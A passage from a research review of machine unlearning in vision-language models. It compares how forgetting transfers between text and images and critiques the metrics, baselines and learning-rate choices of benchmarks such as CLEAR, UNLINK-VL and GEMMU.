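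Unlearning with text alone cut the share of harmful responses from 75.7 to 7.5 per cent on one set of attacks that combine pictures with text, and from 37.5 to 1.8 per cent on another. Unlearning with image-text data cut the shares only to 28.5 and 21.0 per cent, and Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that it can take up to six times as much computing. However, the two training sets differed in content as well as modality. The image-text set was FigStep, a collection of harmful requests written out inside pictures, and its narrow format may explain part of the weaker result.

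Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested the transfer of safety unlearning in both directions on three models. After unlearning on text, fewer than 0.5 per cent of responses to FigStep pictures were harmful in any of the models. After unlearning on images, they tried 72 typed requests on the same topics, and the results varied:

| Model | How picture information reaches the language model | Harmful responses to typed requests |
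|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Through a small projection network | 13.9% |
| IDEFICS | Through connections at many layers | 9.7% |
| InstructBLIP | Compressed into 32 tokens | 2.8% |

Balaji and colleagues attribute the variation to these different connections. That is plausible, but the models also have different image encoders, and the percentages represent only ten, seven and two responses.

For facts about real people and things, the asymmetry is reversed. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces UNLINK-VL, a benchmark built from 250 entities that the tested models could recognise from both a name and a picture. Each of its 11,906 questions about the facts to be forgotten comes in two versions with the same answer. One names the entity, and the other shows a picture and asks about, for example, "the person in the image". The training data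 come in the same two forms, so researchers can unlearn with one and test with the other. The test pictures differ from those used for unlearning.

These are the results for full fine-tuning with NPO, the method that forgot most, on Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Unlearning data | Accuracy on text questions | Accuracy on image-text questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Image and text | 62.9% | 45.2% |

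Unlearning on text removed about 41 per cent of the original accuracy on text questions but only 14 per cent on questions with pictures. Across four methods, each with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, the proportional reduction was on average 21.2 percentage points smaller when unlearning on text had to carry over to pictures, and 12.2 points smaller when unlearning on pictures had to carry over to text. Unlearning carried over less well from text to pictures than from pictures to text in all eight cases, and again with LoRA on a model four times as large.

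In one example, after text-only unlearning with NPO, the model replied that it didn't know the exact location when asked for Taylor Swift's birthplace. When it was shown her picture and asked the same question, it correctly answered "West Reading".

This supports CLEAR's finding that text-only unlearning is not enough for facts about people. It is weaker evidence about images themselves, because the image-text training data still state each fact in words and replace only the entity's name with a picture. UNLINK-VL also does not test whether adding text-only examples to that data would help.

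Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, tested mixtures of training examples, although for unsafe requests rather than fictitious people. They prepared each example as text, as an image and as an image with text, and ran NPO on LLaVA with 68 mixtures. After training on the best mixture, which had 1,000 text examples and 500 image-and-text examples, the model refused or gave irrelevant answers to 97.5 per cent of unsafe requests. The figure was 58.8 per cent with 1,000 text examples alone and 35.3 per cent with 1,000 image-and-text examples alone.

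Some of that advantage may come from the larger number of examples. An even mixture of 1,000 examples reached 46.6 per cent, less than text alone. The best mixture also led the model to refuse safe requests or give irrelevant answers to them 35.1 per cent of the time, compared with 15.9 per cent for image-text data alone. Yao and colleagues caution that forgetting a person's identity may require more image-text data than forgetting unsafe behaviour.

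An earlier experiment may explain the conflicting results. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma-3-4b the names of 100 synthetic people. They trained one copy of the model only on written descriptions of the people's appearance and another only on images. They then tried to overwrite the names by training each copy on wrong ones, using either descriptions or images. Accuracy fell about equally for both kinds of input when the overwriting used the same modality as the original training. The effect was uneven when the modalities differed; for example, overwriting with descriptions hardly affected the image-trained copy's ability to name people from pictures.

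This fits the safety results quite well. A language model probably learns most of its harmful knowledge from text, so unlearning on text should carry over to images more reliably than the reverse. This may also explain why text-only unlearning falls short in CLEAR, where the base model learns about each author from both text and images. However, Wen and colleagues did not test a model trained on both.

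UNLINK-VL is harder to explain this way. A model presumably learned Taylor Swift's birthplace mainly from text, yet unlearning it on text transferred worse than unlearning it with pictures. The kind of target may matter more than whether the model learned it from text or images. Refusing harmful requests is a general behaviour that a model can apply to any input it recognises as harmful. Forgetting one person's birthplace is much narrower, and training may only teach the model not to give the answer after a particular name, in which case a picture of the person could still prompt it. No study has yet varied both the kind of target and the modality it was learned from in the same model, so this remains a conjecture.

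## How far CLEAR's scores can be trusted

A high retain score after unlearning may mean that a method removes its target precisely, or only that it has hardly changed the model. The first version of the CLEAR paper did not separate these possibilities. In that version, Dontsov and colleagues recommended a penalty to prevent collapse, which adds 0.01 times the sum of the absolute values of the LoRA weights to the loss. They used the size of these weights as a rough measure of how much the model had changed, so the penalty discourages change.

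With the penalty, gradient ascent no longer collapsed. Its retain metric was 0.50 instead of 0.00, almost the same as before unlearning. But its forget metric was 0.37 instead of 0.00. The base model scored 0.39 in that experiment and the gold model scored 0.19, so gradient ascent closed only a tenth of the gap between them.

With the penalty, all ten methods had similar scores, with forget metrics between 0.35 and 0.37 and retain metrics of 0.50 or 0.51. Retain fine-tuning, the baseline for having hardly unlearned anything, had a forget metric of 0.36 without any penalty. The penalty made IDK tuning worse, raising its forget metric from 0.30 to 0.37. It therefore prevented collapse mainly by preventing unlearning. Dontsov and colleagues tried only one strength, so a weaker penalty might do better. The abstract of the published version no longer mentions the penalty.

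Anyone judging a result on CLEAR should therefore look at how much of the gap between the base and gold models a method closes, as well as at its retain score.

### What forget quality can detect

Forget quality should help here, because it compares the unlearned model with the gold model directly. In the first version of CLEAR it was the logarithm of a p-value, and values nearer zero counted as better. These are some of the scores:

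| Model | Forget metric | Log forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed by gradient ascent | 0.00 | −13.04 |
| Base model, no unlearning | 0.39 | −61.22 |
| DPO | 0.22 | −91.46 |
| LLMU | 0.25 | −95.12 |

By this score, the ruined model ranks first and the untouched one second, ahead of the two that came closest to the gold model on the forget metric.

The published measure, based on the Jensen-Shannon distance, at least gives collapsed models lower scores than the base model. It still doesn't distinguish forgetting from leaving the model unchanged, since DPO and LLMU score 0.84 and the base model scores 0.85. Even SKU, which damaged the model without making it forget, scores 0.83.

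The measure may be too coarse, or the scores may be right and none of these methods produces a model much like the gold one. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, found something similar on two sets of multiple-choice questions about images, MMBench and ScienceQA. They compared 234 unlearned models with gold models trained only on the retained questions, and set aside 64 that had collapsed. Of the other 170, 132 were closer than the base model to the gold model's accuracy, but 159 were farther from its internal activations, so a model can move toward the gold model's scores without becoming more like it internally.

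The same experiments show that picking the lowest forget score can be misleading. The gold models still answered 77 to 85 per cent of the forgotten questions correctly. At a learning rate of 0.00001, ranking six methods on LLaVA by lowest forget accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by closeness to the gold model. At 0.0001, the order on MMBench was exactly reversed.

### Did the model learn the authors in the first place?

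Unlearning scores mean little if the model never learned the facts during fine-tuning. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this problem in FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench, another benchmark of fictitious people. They showed fine-tuned LLaVA models a picture, prompted them to complete a sentence with the person's name, and measured the probability of the correct name. The average probability per token (a geometric mean) was about 4 per cent for FIUBench and 10 per cent for MLLMU-Bench.

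Kwon and colleagues blame too little repetition and too few simple questions. When they trained models on a single invented person, recall improved as they increased the number of questions from 20 toward 200, but the model began to overfit at about 180. In the best mixture, 70 per cent of the questions both showed and named the person, and 30 per cent showed a picture without the name. Their benchmark, ReMem, has 20 people with 100 images and 100 questions each. After training on it, LLaVA-1.5-7B reproduced 91.5 per cent of the personal details exactly, and 81.3 per cent when the pictures and wording were new.

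Kwon and colleagues did not run these memorisation tests on CLEAR, but there is reason for concern because its roughly 20 images and 20 text questions per author put it at the low end of the range they tried. They also list all of CLEAR's questions as requiring two steps, recognising the person and then recalling the fact. That may overstate the problem, because CLEAR trains models on the two steps separately. Its captions connect faces with names, and TOFU's questions connect names with facts.

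Khan and colleagues turn the concern into a test that anyone can run before unlearning. The base model must answer at least 15 percentage points more of the forget questions than the gold model does, the two must be within 3 points of each other on retained questions, and no forget question may also appear in the retain set. MLLMU-Bench failed, with 18.9 per cent for the base model and 6.2 per cent for the gold model. Khan and colleagues chose the 15-point threshold, and MLLMU-Bench would have passed with a threshold of 12. But with only 100 questions and a gap of under 13 points between the two models, random variation can easily hide the differences between methods.

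Khan and colleagues did not test CLEAR either. Its published scores show that the models learned something, since the base model's forget metric is higher than the gold model's by 0.16 for LLaVA and 0.35 for Qwen2-VL-2B. These are combined scores, so the 15-point threshold doesn't apply.

Later work gives more reason to check CLEAR's scores. In *MMUNLEARNER*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on CLEAR and compared their text answers with the reference answers. Before any unlearning, the overlap was 0.37 for LLaVA and only 0.12 for Qwen2-VL-7B, while Maini and colleagues had reached 0.98 with Llama 2 on TOFU. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because Huo and colleagues used a version of ROUGE-L that penalises long answers. Even so, a score that starts at 0.12 can't fall much further during unlearning.

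Word overlap is a poor way to check learning. Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA to memorise some of MLLMU-Bench's biographies and compared it with a model that had never seen them. The trained model named the right person 62 per cent of the time, and the other model never did. Their word-overlap scores were closer, at 0.45 and 0.28, because the biographies share so much of their wording. Counting correct names, genres and birthplaces would be more informative on CLEAR too.

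A coding error can also prevent learning without any visible sign. When Khan and colleagues deliberately calculated the loss on the question as well as the answer, the training run finished normally, but the extra accuracy on the forget questions fell from 31 points to −4.

### New pictures of the same people

CLEAR tests forgetting on the same examples used for unlearning, so a model could learn to fail on those pictures of Akabueze and still recognise him in a new one. Chew and colleagues raise this and two other objections to CLEAR and similar benchmarks, and they built their own benchmark, GEMMU, to avoid these problems.

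GEMMU covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. For each one, researchers use five images for unlearning and ten others, with reworded questions, for testing. Chew and colleagues found that models forgot less on new examples than on those used for unlearning, and that the difference was much larger for questions with images than for text alone. A likely reason is that a person or a building can look different in every photograph.

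The retain score has the same problem. If a method trains on the retain set, researchers later test the model on questions it was trained on, so its score can stay high even if its knowledge has become narrower. CLEAR has enough images of each fictitious author to hold some back from training, as Chew and colleagues did for 40 of them.

### One learning rate for every method

The choice of 0.00001 as CLEAR's shared learning rate can determine which method does best. Chew and colleagues compared KL minimisation with RMU on LLaVA, using GEMMU's data. At 0.00001, RMU was clearly better and KL minimisation seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL minimisation did much better than RMU.

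They then searched for the best learning rate for each method. The table sets the results for LLaVA beside what happened in CLEAR's main experiment:

| Method | Best learning rate found in GEMMU | Result in CLEAR at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000001 | Collapse |
| NPO | 0.00001 | Loss of most retained knowledge |
| Gradient difference | 0.00005 | Collapse |
| KL minimisation | 0.00005 | Collapse |
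| RMU | 0.00005 | Collapse |
| LLMU | 0.00005 | Partial forgetting |
| SCRUB | 0.0001 | No forgetting |
| IDK tuning | 0.0002 | Very little forgetting |

The best learning rates differ by a factor of 200. SCRUB and IDK tuning, which barely changed the model in CLEAR, needed rates 10 and 20 times higher in GEMMU. Their poor results in CLEAR may therefore be due more to the learning rate than to the methods. In another GEMMU test, IDK tuning had essentially no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B at three of four learning rates, even after eight epochs, but worked at the highest.

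But these rates won't necessarily work in CLEAR. KL minimisation had no effect in GEMMU at the rate that destroyed the model in CLEAR, so the right rate depends on the data and the rest of the training setup. Six of the eight best rates are also at the edge of the range that Chew and colleagues searched, so better ones may lie outside it. Each method needs its own search on CLEAR, using examples that are not part of the final test.

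### Invented facts and real ones

Chew and colleagues' remaining objection is that facts learned in a short fine-tuning are too easy to remove. They used NPO with identical settings on 40 of CLEAR's invented people and on real people whom the models knew from pretraining. On both LLaVA and Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on the invented people fell sharply within the first epoch, while accuracy on the real people fell much more slowly. The difference was smaller when they averaged over eight methods, partly because some did nothing and others destroyed the model.

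They also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose that unlearning has to lower the model's score on its target by γ, and that the score can change by at most K for each unit of distance the weights move. The weights then have to move at least γ/K. Suppose also that the original weights are nearly ideal for everything else the model knows, so that moving them a distance d brings a gain of at most ε₀d and a loss of at least (μ/2)d². The net loss of other knowledge is then at least

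μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

which is above zero if ε₀ is smaller than μγ/(2K). For fine-tuned facts, Chew and colleagues argue, the loss can be zero, because it is always possible to go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning.

The argument depends heavily on the (μ/2)d² term, which assumes that moving the weights in any direction eventually harms other knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The half of the argument about fine-tuned facts also doesn't quite fit CLEAR, since going back to the earlier weights would remove the 180 retained authors along with the 20 forgotten ones. CLEAR's gold model matches the base model on the retain metric, so a solution without loss exists, but unlearning methods have trouble finding it.

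The experiment is better evidence than the proof, and it suggests that success on CLEAR may not carry over to real people. But a matching gold model is practical only for fine-tuned facts, which is why Khan and colleagues chose them for their own study.

GEMMU's results show why a gold model matters. Chew and colleagues rank methods by accuracy on retained things minus accuracy on forgotten ones, so forgetting more always helps. Gradient difference came first on LLaVA, with 0 per cent on multiple-choice text questions about the forgotten things. GEMMU's sample questions have four options, so random guessing would get about a quarter of them right. Comparison with a gold model would have shown that the method forgot too much. CLEAR is therefore the better test of whether a method goes too far, though GEMMU is the better test of whether it works on knowledge from pretraining.

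### Comparing results from different papers

Two papers can report results on CLEAR but measure opposite things. Huo and colleagues want a model to stop recognising a person's face but keep what it knows about the person from text. Their method, MMUnlearner, trains only on questions with images. It changes a weight only if the weight matters at least as much for the knowledge to be removed as for the knowledge to be kept, as measured by squared gradients. Even if a model met their standard perfectly, a user could still type Aurelio Beltran's name and read his life story, which CLEAR would count as a failure.

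*Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MIP-Editor, a method designed to remove both kinds of knowledge. It looks for a chain of influential neurons running through the layers, sets them to zero and then retrains only them. The retraining pushes activations for the forgotten people in a random direction, much as RMU does, and restores knowledge of everyone else.

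These are the two methods' results on CLEAR, before and after unlearning. The image columns give accuracy on questions about pictures, and the text columns give ROUGE-L:

| Study and model | Images, forgotten | Images, retained | Text, forgotten | Text, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63.3% → 36.2% | 54.0% → 46.6% | 0.37 → 0.35 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
| Huo and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.0% → 50.0% | 70.9% → 70.9% | 0.12 → 0.12 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
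| Li and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.7% → 6.4% | 43.5% → 52.7% | 0.35 → 0.14 | 0.35 → 0.23 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 72.3% → 3.2% | 73.4% → 24.1% | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

Ranking the methods from this table would be a mistake, because an unchanged text score for the forgotten authors is a success for MMUnlearner but would be a failure for MIP-Editor. Neither paper gives scores for a gold model, although Huo and colleagues trained one on the retain set as the reference for NPO. Without those scores, it is hard to say how low accuracy on forgotten faces should be. MIP-Editor's accuracies of 3.2 and 6.4 per cent are so low that the model is probably avoiding the correct answers or giving unusable ones. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MIP-Editor also reduced accuracy on retained faces by two thirds. On LLaVA that accuracy rose, probably because the method trains on the retain set.

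LLaVA started at 63.3 per cent in one paper and 44.7 per cent in the other, although both groups probably used the same forget set. The percentages in both papers fit a set of 188 picture questions, about as many as there would be for ten authors. Gradient difference lowered the score to 47.3 per cent in Huo and colleagues' experiments and 14.4 per cent in Li and colleagues'. With NPO, the results were 40.4 and 10.6 per cent. Since the same method on the same model can give results about 30 points apart, a new method's lead over baselines from another paper means very little.

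Huo and colleagues also warn that CLEAR is unstable. In their experiments, even minor changes to the training settings could reduce a model's accuracy to 0 per cent. They suspect the pictures are the cause, because PhotoMaker did not always make the same author look like the same person. They don't measure this, but their results on MLLMU-Bench were more stable, so something about CLEAR may well be responsible. Dontsov and colleagues' own results also suggest instability. NPO left LLaVA with a forget metric of 0.36 and a retain metric of 0.51 in the first version of their paper, but 0.11 and 0.14 in the published version.

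Huo and colleagues therefore treat their CLEAR results as a useful reference and base most of their analysis on MLLMU-Bench. Researchers who rely on CLEAR should start every method, including the baselines, from the same fine-tuned model, run it with several random seeds, and report how often it collapses.
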